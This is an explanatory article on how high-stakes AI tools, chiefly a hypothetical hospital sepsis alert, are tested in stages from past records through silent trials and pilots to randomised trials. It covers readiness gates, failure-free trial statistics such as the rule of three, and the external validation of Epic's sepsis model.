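# How high-stakes AI tools are tested in stages before release

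## The stages of testing and the people who take part

Staged testing means trying a new tool under conditions increasingly close to real use and deciding after each stage whether to continue. Drug developers have worked this way for decades, but the practice is newer for artificial intelligence (AI) tools. Most of the published evidence on AI tools comes from medicine, though wrong outputs can also injure people in air traffic control, emergency dispatch, weather forecasting, road vehicles and defence. A tool's operator is the trained person who uses it at work, such as a nurse, traffic manager, dispatcher or forecaster. Operators stand between the output and its consequences, which makes these tools harder to test than software that acts by itself on a fixed input.

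An invented hospital alert for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, illustrates the stages. Sepsis accounts for nearly a fifth of deaths worldwide (van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023, *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*), and early treatment can save lives. The alert uses each patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate their risk, and messages the ward nurse when that risk passes a threshold. Its developers first run it on three years of old records, where they already know who fell ill. Next they test it on simulated patients, including some who deteriorate in ways rarely found in the records, and cut off the laboratory data to see how well the software works without it. The hospital then connects it to the real wards for three months, but sends every alert to a file that the wards'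 nurses and doctors cannot open. After that, twenty nurses and doctors work through recorded cases in a training room, with and without the alert. Six nurses on one ward then start to use it on their own patients, while a senior doctor reviews every alert and can switch the system off. Finally, the hospital group randomly selects twenty of forty wards to get the alert, while the other twenty carry on as before.

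### The order of the stages

These stages differ in whether evaluators test the machine alone or with its operators, and in whether the setting is live, so that decisions affect real people.

| Stage | Machine alone or with operators? | Live? | Who could be harmed | New question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Alone | No | Nobody through their care; a data leak could expose the patients in the records | Does the tool pick out the right cases in records that its developers held back? |
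| Simulator | Either | No | Nobody | How does the tool behave in rare or dangerous situations? |
| Silent trial | Alone | Live data, no effect on care | Almost nobody, since staff work as usual | Does the tool still work on today's patients and through the hospital's own data feeds? |
| Expert operators outside live service | Together | No | No patients | Do trained people decide better with the tool than without it? |
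| Supervised pilot | Together | Yes | Patients of the few operators who use the tool | Can tool, operators and procedures work together safely in real service? |
| Randomised trial | Together | Yes | Patients in every unit that takes part | Do people fare better with the tool than under usual practice? |

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, use "live" only for evaluations in which the decisions directly affect patient care. A silent trial runs the tool on live data but hides the output from those who act, so by that definition it is not a live evaluation. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, call it a minimal-risk environment because a wrong prediction that no clinician sees cannot change anyone's treatment.

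The risk rises sharply at the pilot and extends to people the alert was not designed for. A false alarm may lead to antibiotics for a patient without sepsis, and van der Vegt and colleagues list such over-prescription among the effects that a hospital has to monitor once alerts go live. A nurse may also check on a patient later than she otherwise would have, because she was reassured when no alert appeared.

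From the first row to the last, the tests cover more of the tool. Van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI*, divide a hospital tool into four components: the model, the pipeline that delivers its data, the interface that presents its output, and the clinical workflow around it. A test on past records needs only the model and a fixed dataset. The silent trial adds the pipeline, including the late entries and missing values that occur in a working hospital. In their framework, SALIENT, the pilot adds the interface and workflow. An experiment in a training room can include the interface earlier, but it can hardly reproduce the workflow of a night shift.

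The best argument for making a pilot its own stage is that some failures appear only when operators use the tool in real conditions. The silent trial, which has no operators, and the training-room experiment, which lacks real conditions, both miss these failures. A nurse with eight patients who has already answered eleven false alarms that night will treat the twelfth alarm differently from a nurse in a quiet room with one case on the screen. Vasey and colleagues, whose guideline came out of a consensus process with 151 experts, also concluded that even careful study of users before clinical introduction will not reliably reveal every problem that appears in live use.

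*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of eighteen studies of clinical AI after its development, sets out a framework for what claims each kind of study can support. A test on the developers' own past records supports a claim about initial performance, but cannot establish that the tool will work in another hospital. A silent trial supports a claim about real-time behaviour at one site, but not about what happens when clinicians interact with the tool in routine care. The review acknowledges that this framework is a reasoned heuristic that nobody has validated, but it guards against the common error of citing very different kinds of studies as if they all supported the same claim.

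No authority has fixed the order in the table. Vasey and colleagues found in 2022 that the field had no commonly agreed names or definitions for its stages, and the schemes still differ. SALIENT has five stages, starting with the definition of the problem, and does not include a simulator. A 2026 review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, proposes six stages. It splits the work on past records in two, so that data from other places and later years are tested separately, and it ends with surveillance after release. *Deep Learning Approaches for Automated Prediction of Treatment Response* (2025) describes a four-step scheme that does include simulation and calls for clinicians and operators to take part in it. Even the silent trial has several names. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial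 Intelligence, in context*, give "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as alternatives. All these schemes move from past data to live service, and from testing the tool alone to testing it with the people who use it.

Much of this borrows from drug trials. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, based their phases on those trials, and Vasey and colleagues compare early live evaluation with phases 1 and 2, in which drug developers check safety and performance before the large phase 3 trial. Surgery is arguably the better model. A pill has the same composition whoever prescribes it, whereas the result of a new operation depends on the surgeon, who improves with practice while the technique itself is still changing. Likewise, an AI tool's results depend on its operators, who improve with practice while the tool is still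 changing. The drug analogy can also make a large dataset look like evidence of real use, because a drug that thousands of patients have taken has been used a good deal in practice. *From scanner to scalpel* (2026), which adapts a surgical framework to AI, warns that an algorithm may have learned from millions of past observations and still have no evidence from live use.

Between stages there is a gate, a decision point with criteria for going on, going back or stopping. Going back is not unusual. Kwong and colleagues built a model to detect obstructed kidneys in infants, revised it after a poor first silent trial, and then ran a second silent trial on new patients. They could not count the first group of patients as a fresh test of the revised model, because they had used data from those patients to revise it.

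For the same reason, evaluators want a frozen version of the system, which nobody changes while the test runs. The review of heart-rhythm drugs recommends one from the silent trial onwards. Vasey and colleagues report mixed opinions among their experts and recommend a looser rule: developers may revise the tool during early live use if they do it safely and report it, but should freeze the version for the later comparative trial. The looser rule seems sensible for moving a misplaced button, but it is harder to defend for changing the model itself, which can invalidate the results of the silent trial.

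Published studies of a tool rarely cover every stage. In their sepsis review, van der Vegt and colleagues sorted the published studies of eight groups of algorithms by stage. No group had a published study at all four stages (past records, silent trial, pilot and large trial), and only two had a published silent trial. Hospitals may have run tests that they never published, but those are of little use to an outsider who wants to judge the tool.

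### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. NASA describes it as proof that a product conforms to its requirements. For example, the specification of the sepsis alert might require a message within sixty seconds of any laboratory result that raises the estimated risk above 8 per cent. Engineers can check this with a stopwatch and a test file. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* (2025), part of an online reference work for systems engineers, presents verification as the question of whether the engineers built the system correctly, and validation as the question of whether they built the correct system for its intended use.

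The alert can pass the first check and fail the second if every message arrives within sixty seconds but appears on a screen at a desk where nobody sits at night. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a presentation to a systems engineering symposium, define validation of a product as checking whether it satisfies the customer's needs when representative operators run it in a representative environment. They also apply verification and validation to the requirements themselves. Somebody has to ask whether nurses can work with a threshold of 8 per cent, because even perfect verification against a bad threshold will not show that the threshold is bad.

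Medical papers often use "validation" more narrowly, to mean checking a model's accuracy on data, so "internal validation" may mean only a test on held-back records from the same hospital. The phrase "clinically validated" in a brochure can therefore refer to almost any row of the table. The terms are unsettled outside medicine too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invites comment on the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification in a draft framework for AI. NIST also asks reviewers of its July 2025 *Outline* for a proposed standard on the subject whether the map of concepts is consistent and sufficient.

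Verification and validation gather evidence, while certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements for an intended use. In medicine, Vasey and colleagues define the intended use as one the developers state in advance, including the condition, the patients, the users, the place of use and how the tool works. An alert certified for adults on general wards is therefore not certified for a children's hospital. Certification also does not settle whether a particular ward should switch the alert on next Monday. That requires a judgement of operational readiness, meaning whether the tool, operators, procedures and fallback together are fit for live use. Some industries express this readiness as a level on a numbered scale.

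Staged testing is easiest for a bounded system, one with a fixed task and specified operating conditions. The sepsis alert, for example, takes known measurements and returns a number. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can summarise a patient's notes, suggest a diagnosis, draft a letter to the family and do many other things that nobody listed before its release. El Arab and colleagues distinguish such models by their output, which is free text and apparent reasoning instead of a fixed score or class. But the difficulty starts earlier, with the requirements, because without a list of tasks there is no complete specification to verify the model against and no single group of representative operators to validate it with. Developers can still test such a model at length, and a hospital can narrow it to one task and test that, but a result for one use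 does not automatically carry over to another.

### The operator's three roles

Operators in these tests judge the tool's output. A nurse, for example, knows which alerts made sense and which came an hour after she had called the doctor. She also guards against the tool's errors, since the hospital relies on her to ignore false alarms and notice patients the alerts missed. And she is part of the system under test, because the patient's care depends on both the alert and her response to it. Vasey and colleagues debated this last point at length and concluded that users are themselves study participants, about whom researchers collect data and from whom they might seek consent. A tool may help a nurse with twenty years' experience but not a new one, or the reverse.

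When staff act as a barrier against a tool's errors, they can unintentionally hide those errors from its evaluators. Suppose that 100 patients on the pilot ward develop sepsis and the alert flags 80 of them in time. The nurses notice that 15 of the other 20 look grey and confused, and start treatment. The ward's figures show that 95 of 100 patients were treated in time. An evaluator who has only those figures cannot tell whether the alert found all 95 or the nurses found some of them. The hospital then extends the alert to a short-staffed ward, where it again flags 80 of 100 patients but the nurses catch only 5 of the other 20. The number treated in time drops to 85, with no change in the software.

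Good work by operators can also make a tool look worse than it is. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient recovers before sepsis develops, the record may show a false alarm. Van der Vegt and colleagues list this feedback loop as a concern when retraining a model on data collected while it was in use, and El Arab and colleagues cite work in which such loops made a successful model appear to deteriorate. Evaluators therefore can't know in advance whether nurses' actions will raise or lower a tool's measured performance on the ward, so they can't correct for those actions by subtracting a fixed amount from the results.

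Asking the nurses for their opinion is of limited help. A nurse who has compensated for the alert's faults for months may accurately remember that things went well. If she followed a wrong alert, she cannot honestly report the tool's mistake without also reporting her own. Her judgement also shifts with use, because operators adjust their trust in a system as they gain experience with it. Vasey and colleagues note that this trust, warranted or not, affects how much the tool influences the final decision, but they left it out of their checklist because the field has no accepted way to measure it. Too much trust produces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, and an operator with this bias no longer works as a barrier against the tool's mistakes.

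Evaluators can untangle part of this by recording four things separately: the tool's output, the operator's judgment before seeing it, the operator's subsequent action, and the patient's outcome. A 2026 review of AI in radiotherapy, *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, calls on researchers to document how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations, and to start before they have established its accuracy. Keeping these records separate takes almost no extra work in a silent trial. Kwong and colleagues had one team treat the infants without seeing any predictions while another team recorded the predictions. In live service, the operator's prior judgment is the hardest of the four to record, because a nurse who must write down her own assessment before opening the alert loses time at the bedside and uses the tool in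 a way that no ward would keep up after the trial. A hospital can require this step in a random sample of cases and accept a rougher estimate.

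## Judging readiness: criteria, levels and what failure-free trials prove

At each gate, someone has to decide from these records whether the tool can move on to the next stage. The decision is easy if the alert has missed half the patients with sepsis. It is harder when nothing has gone wrong, because the tool may be safe or the trial may have been too short to expose its faults.

### Setting a gate

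Before the sepsis alert moves from its silent trial to the six nurses, the hospital might require it to meet three criteria. The alert must have flagged, before a doctor started treatment, at least 75 of every 100 patients who developed sepsis. It must have raised no more than four false alarms per ward per shift. Laboratory results must have reached it within ten minutes on 99 days out of 100. These figures are invented, but a real hospital should also judge each criterion separately. If it combined them into one score, the alert could pass because of an excellent detection rate even though its data feed failed every tenth night.

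Thresholds like these apply at the end of a stage, while a stop rule applies during it. In the pilot, the senior doctor might have to switch the alert off if it goes silent for two hours, or if a patient comes to serious harm after a nurse relied on it. A stop rule needs a fallback, because if the nurses have come to rely on the alert and stopped their own four-hourly checks, switching it off leaves patients with less protection than they had before the trial. The night staff also need the authority to switch it off without waking a manager.

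The hospital should settle all this before the stage begins, partly because changing the rules later can make an unreliable alert more likely to pass. Suppose the hospital requires 300 uses in a row without a serious failure, and the alert fails seriously once in every 100 uses on average. The alert then has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the team may restart the count after each failure, its chance of passing within five attempts rises to about 22 per cent, even though the alert is no better. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results has a similar effect and is harder for an outsider to detect.

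The people who built the tool know it best, but they also have the most to lose from a decision to stop. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a process in which the review panel changes as a project advances. The head of the research team reviews the first ideas alone. Engineers from outside the research group join once the code becomes a prototype, and the panel for the final go or no-go decision represents everyone with a stake in the system. For the sepsis alert, that would include ward nurses. It would also be sensible for the final decision to rest with someone whose budget and reputation do not depend on the launch.

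Published frameworks give hospitals little help in setting thresholds. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026), a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covers 46 frameworks for evaluating clinical AI or reporting on it. Only two had been tested empirically themselves, such as for whether different assessors reach the same score. The review also rated how rigorously 44 of the frameworks approach validation, leaving out two that dealt only with ethics. Five earned the top rating, which required a framework to demand tests on data independent of the development set and to consider the design of the study behind those data. Thirty-nine of the 44 served research, and only four set out to assess clinical usefulness.

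Those counts probably make the field look worse than it is. Many of the 46, including the guideline by Vasey and colleagues, are checklists for writing up a study, which don't normally prescribe how to validate a tool. The reviewers also counted a guide to writing prompts for public health work and a simulation study of sample sizes, and few people would call either an evaluation framework. But while a hospital can learn from these documents what to measure and disclose, it can rarely learn what result is good enough to let six nurses start using an alert.

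### Readiness levels

Engineers often summarise a system's progress as a number. NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles behind a technology, to 9, when it has worked on real missions. Lavin and colleagues considered the full spacecraft process excessive for machine learning and wrote a lighter version, with levels from 0 to 9. Levels 0 and 1 cover ideas and small experiments. The work then moves through simulated test beds, prototype code and a proof of concept on real data to level 5, where researchers hand it over to product developers. At level 7, engineers connect the model to existing systems. Level 8 includes a silent trial and a canary test, in which a small share of users get the new version first. It ends with the decision on whether to deploy. At level 9, the system is in use and monitored.

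Two of their rules are more useful than the numbering. A system's level is that of its least mature part, so an excellent model with a half-built data feed counts as half-built. Any change to a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or earlier. The evidence for the scheme as a whole is thin. Lavin and colleagues describe projects in which it helped, largely their own, but don't compare them with similar projects that did not use it. A level also shows which tests a system has passed, but not by how much. Two sepsis alerts can both be at level 8 while one misses three times as many patients as the other.

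The machine-learning levels deal mainly with code, data and models. The ANSI/HFES 400 standard, from the American National Standards Institute and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, defines human readiness levels, which rate how ready a system is for the people who will use it. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), which adapts NASA's scale to autonomous systems, presents technology, machine-learning and human levels together. Comparing them is worthwhile because a system can score high on one scale and low on another. After a faultless silent trial, the sepsis alert might score near the top of the technology scale but near the bottom of the human scale, because no nurse has seen its screen. If the hospital extended the least-mature-part rule to operators, it would use the human score.

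Defence organisations distinguish developmental from operational testing, much as engineers distinguish verification from validation. In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its technical requirements, usually under controlled conditions. In operational testing, typical users try to carry out their mission with it in realistic conditions. For AI, *Testing and Evaluation*, a guidance page from the US defence department's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, lists separate test frameworks for models, systems integration, human users and operations. The office also wants programmes to set clear indicators for retiring a capability, which people easily forget to do when everyone expects it to move to the next stage.

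### The rule of three

Suppose that the six nurses use the alert 300 times without a failure. The hospital has defined a failure as a message about the wrong patient, which is rare but could lead to serious harm. If every use fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from this formula. The chance of a clean run is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

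(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. This means that if the true rate were above 1 per cent, fewer than 5 in 100 such trials would finish without a failure. The probability that this alert's failure rate is below 1 per cent is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the hospital knew about the alert beforehand.

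The clean trial is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 per cent, which means up to 30 expected failures if the hospital's next stage has 3,000 uses. If there are 30 and the nurses catch 60 per cent of them, by noticing that the name on the message does not fit the patient, 12 would get through.

The same calculation works for any expansion. After n clean uses, a next stage k times as large has kn uses. At the bound of 3/n failures per use, that stage would have 3k expected failures. If operators catch a share c of them, 3k(1 − c) get through.

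| Size of next stage | Nobody catches failures | Operators catch 60% | Operators catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the clean trial | 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 times as large | 9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 times as large | 30 | 12 | 3 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the clean trial, so going from 30 clean uses to 300 carries the same upper bound on expected failures as going from 3,000 to 30,000. A longer trial helps only if the hospital keeps the next stage the same size, so that k falls. If nurses catch 60 per cent of failures, the hospital would need 3,600 clean uses to keep the bound below one uncaught failure in a next stage of 3,000 uses, which is more uses than that stage contains.

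The nurses had nothing to catch in a trial without failures, so the 60 per cent catch rate has to come from another source, such as an experiment in which researchers plant wrong messages. The hospital must also know what it counted when it recorded zero failures. If it counted only harmed patients, the bound already includes the effect of the nurses' catches, and multiplying by 1 − c would count that effect twice.

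These figures apply only if nobody intervenes during the next stage, and a stop rule can lower them a great deal. Suppose the hospital pauses the alert as soon as a nurse catches and reports one wrong message. If nurses catch 60 per cent of wrong messages, the average number missed before the first catch is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.7, instead of 12. If they catch 10 per cent, it is nine. The rule therefore protects patients well only if operators are good at catching failures. It will also interrupt trials of some tools that are reliable enough to continue, because an alert that fails once in 1,000 uses would still produce about three failures in 3,000. The hospital can use the pause to investigate, without necessarily ending the trial.

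### When the assumptions fail

Uses of the same tool are seldom independent. The 300 messages may concern only 60 patients, and a mislabelled bed may make every message about a patient wrong. If errors always affected all of a patient's messages, the hospital would have only 60 independent observations and the bound would be 5 per cent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides when to override a self-driving car's planned move, and accept that its successive decisions are at best approximately independent. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, find this approximation tolerable for rare mishaps if each trip or mile counts as one use. A hospital can similarly count patients or shifts instead of messages.

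A clean record also applies only to the mix of cases that produced it. If 30 of the 300 uses took place at night, the bound on the night-time failure rate is about 10 per cent, even if the alert never failed by day. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that test cases must be statistically representative of later use, and knew of no way to apply a reliability estimate from one environment to another. Later methods are a little more flexible. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates failure probabilities separately for each driving situation. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) combines a vehicle's winter record with the assessor's confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous, and derives a cautious estimate for summer. That helps only when the new setting is no harsher, so it does not suit a hospital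 that starts on its best-staffed ward and then expands to wards with fewer staff.

Failures can also go unnoticed. If staff notice only half of them, a clean record that limits the rate of noticed failures to 1 per cent means the true rate could be as high as 2 per cent. A sepsis alert can look false because early treatment worked, and reviewers of self-driving cars face the same problem. After a car brakes, they have to reconstruct from the logs what would probably have happened if it hadn't. Salako and Muhammad found that counting failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the counts cautiously.

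Finally, the bound applies only to the version that the hospital tested. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired software for a long time without failures. Updates may also arrive without the hospital requesting them. *Statement 35*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, tells agencies to phase in new systems and to understand automatic model updates, and ways to disable them, before deployment. Strictly, the hospital's count returns to zero after a change. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops a way to give the old record partial credit, but the assessor needs some justified belief about how the old and new failure rates are related.

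### Failures too rare to test for

The rule of three also applies to hours of operation. Showing that a tool fails less than once in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months for a single installation. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in 10 million hours. Showing a rate that low takes 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years for a single installation.

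Butler and Finelli give the example of a flight system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would only reduce the wait to 114 years. Running the tests faster than real time can help in principle. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each input took a tenth of a second to test. But digital flight control receives around ten inputs a second or more, and somebody still has to check whether each answer was right.

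Even when engineers repair faults as they appear, each further gain in reliability takes more testing, because common faults surface before rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault after it caused a failure. By the 40th failure, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

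Road vehicles face the same difficulty, though their target is less extreme. In "Driving to Safety" (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars must travel to show a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. Strigini (2021) reports that 95 per cent confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 vehicles at 25 miles an hour. This matches the rule of three, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the US average.

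Measuring reliability is still useful. If the sepsis alert misses 20 patients in 100, a busy hospital will find that out without a very large trial. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at a British defence laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss opportunities to reduce risk by merely following a standard. Failures that are both rare and severe are the difficult case, because anyone who waited for enough evidence before any live use would never start.

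### Expanding a step at a time

Bishop and colleagues address this difficulty by requiring confidence only about the next period of operation. A regulator deciding whether to let a small fleet run for another year needs enough confidence that the fleet will get through that year without a mishap, rather than an estimate of the vehicles' lifetime death rate. A year without mishaps can then support the case for a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation over which this confidence holds.

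Bishop and colleagues start from what the engineers believed before the trial. Suppose the engineers had good reason to be 90 per cent sure that a vehicle's driving software had no fault that could cause a mishap. For the other 10 per cent, the researchers assume whichever failure rate gives the most pessimistic forecast. A vehicle with a very high rate would probably have had a mishap in the trial, and one with a very low rate would probably get through the next stage without one, so the worst case lies in between. If the next stage is five times as long as the clean trial, the worst case is a vehicle that has a mishap about once every 2.7 trial lengths. It has a 69 per cent chance of passing the trial cleanly but only a 16 per cent chance of getting through the next stage. Combining these chances with the original 90 per cent gives 94 per cent confidence, after a clean trial, that the next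 stage will pass without a mishap.

The result depends heavily on the starting belief, as the table in their paper shows. To have 95 per cent confidence in a next stage as long as the clean trial, the engineers must have been 82 per cent sure before the trial that the system was free of such faults. They must have been 93 per cent sure for a stage ten times as long, and 95 per cent sure for one a hundred times as long, in which case the clean trial has added almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is a good reason to expand in small steps.

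They give an example of such steps for a complex vehicle on public roads, whose software nobody would claim is faultless. The engineers are 80 per cent confident that it has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, which for a short test is almost as good as having none. The engineers want 90 per cent confidence in each step, which lets the next step be three times as long as all the accident-free operation so far. One vehicle runs for a month, then three vehicles run for a month, then nine. If the fleet stays at nine, those 13 accident-free vehicle-months support another 39, which nine vehicles complete in 4.3 months.

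A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. With a fivefold extension, one failure-free year supports five more years if the number of vehicles stays constant, but only about 17 months if a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate. In another example, a pilot of five vehicles runs for two years and a factory then begins to add ten a month, which cuts the horizon to 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year before going up to ten keeps the horizon above 15 months. A hospital group that turns on the alert ward by ward must also choose how fast to expand.

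The weak point is the starting belief. If it is wrong, passengers and bystanders of the early fleet will be the ones who find out. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), which uses similar methods, concludes that other evidence could make up for missing road tests only if it justified very strong prior beliefs. For example, 90 per cent confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than RAND's target would reduce the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. Experts have been badly wrong about systems they had developed and checked at great expense. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) adds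 the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where assessments made before operation failed badly.

The method also relies on the assumptions of the rule of three, including an unchanged system and the same mix of cases. Bishop and colleagues consider it most suitable for simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines and factories, and for the first months of more complex ones. They would extend it to a new version if the developers could show convincingly that the change made nothing worse. For the sepsis alert, it would suit wrong-patient messages, which good engineering might plausibly rule out, but not missed cases, which everyone expects from the first day. A single mishap destroys all the confidence built by the clean record. They think this is the right response early on, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is a very strong warning about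 a vehicle that should have fewer than one in 100 million.

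## Tests on past records and in simulators

Much of the starting belief in these calculations comes from running the tool by itself on past records or in a simulator. Such tests cost little and can cover thousands of cases in an afternoon, but a tool can score impressively on them and later do worse than expected on the ward.

### Validation on past records

Suppose the developers of the sepsis alert have records of 100,000 hospital stays. In an internal validation, they train the model on 70,000 stays and test it on the other 30,000, from the same wards and years. A good result shows the model has learned patterns instead of memorising patients. In a later-period validation, they test it on stays from the year after the training data ends, by which time the hospital may have changed its antibiotics policy or bought a new laboratory analyser. An external validation uses another hospital's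 records and is usually the most informative check, especially if the evaluators had no part in building the model.

Evaluators often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUC does not depend on the threshold at which the alert goes off, so a hospital can't use it to predict how many alerts its nurses will receive.

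Past data can mislead through leakage, which means the test gives the model information that would be unavailable or useless in real use. In a simple case, the same patient appears in both the training and the test records. Subtler cases involve timing. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics, so a model that uses antibiotic orders as a warning sign can do well by repeating what doctors already suspect. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool in hundreds of US hospitals, used antibiotics in this way. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this use of antibiotics among the possible reasons the first version performed poorly outside its developer's own tests.

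A change in the mix of patients can alter a model's results even if it works equally well on each type of patient. Suppose an alert flags 60 per cent of patients with sepsis and 12 per cent of the others. In a hospital where 6 per cent of patients develop sepsis, about one flagged patient in four has it. In a hospital where only 2 per cent do, about one in eleven has it. Often the model is also less accurate for some types of patient than for others. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the Epic model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

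Earlier decisions shape the labels, and this is the hardest problem to fix. It is rarely clear from old records who had sepsis, so researchers infer it partly from what doctors did. Under the criteria that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient with failing organs counts as a sepsis case only if staff also ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, and doctors recognise and treat 80 of them. The alert flags 60 of those 80, and 15 of the 20 whom the doctors missed. An evaluator working from the records will count 80 cases, 60 detections and 15 false alarms, even though those 15 are the patients whom the alert could have helped most.

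### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018. The company had built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system from December 2018 to October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes during these stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7 per cent).

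The AUC was 0.63, well below the developer's figures. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was 33 per cent, and only about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. The model looks worse still when compared with what doctors were already doing, because only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not received antibiotics in good time. Staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find one such patient.

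Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's response that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses. At a higher threshold, however, the model would have caught even fewer cases, and changing the threshold cannot raise the AUC. Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. A Michigan researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

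Other evaluations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). The lowest figure, slightly worse than chance, came from a test that discarded every score calculated after clinicians had recognised sepsis. When some of those scores were included, the AUC for the same hospital stays was 0.62. Much of the model's apparent performance in those stays came from patients whom staff were already treating or investigating.

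Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had done this. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each site.

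| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The researchers also excluded from these percentages patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and a nurse on the ward would regard them as missed.

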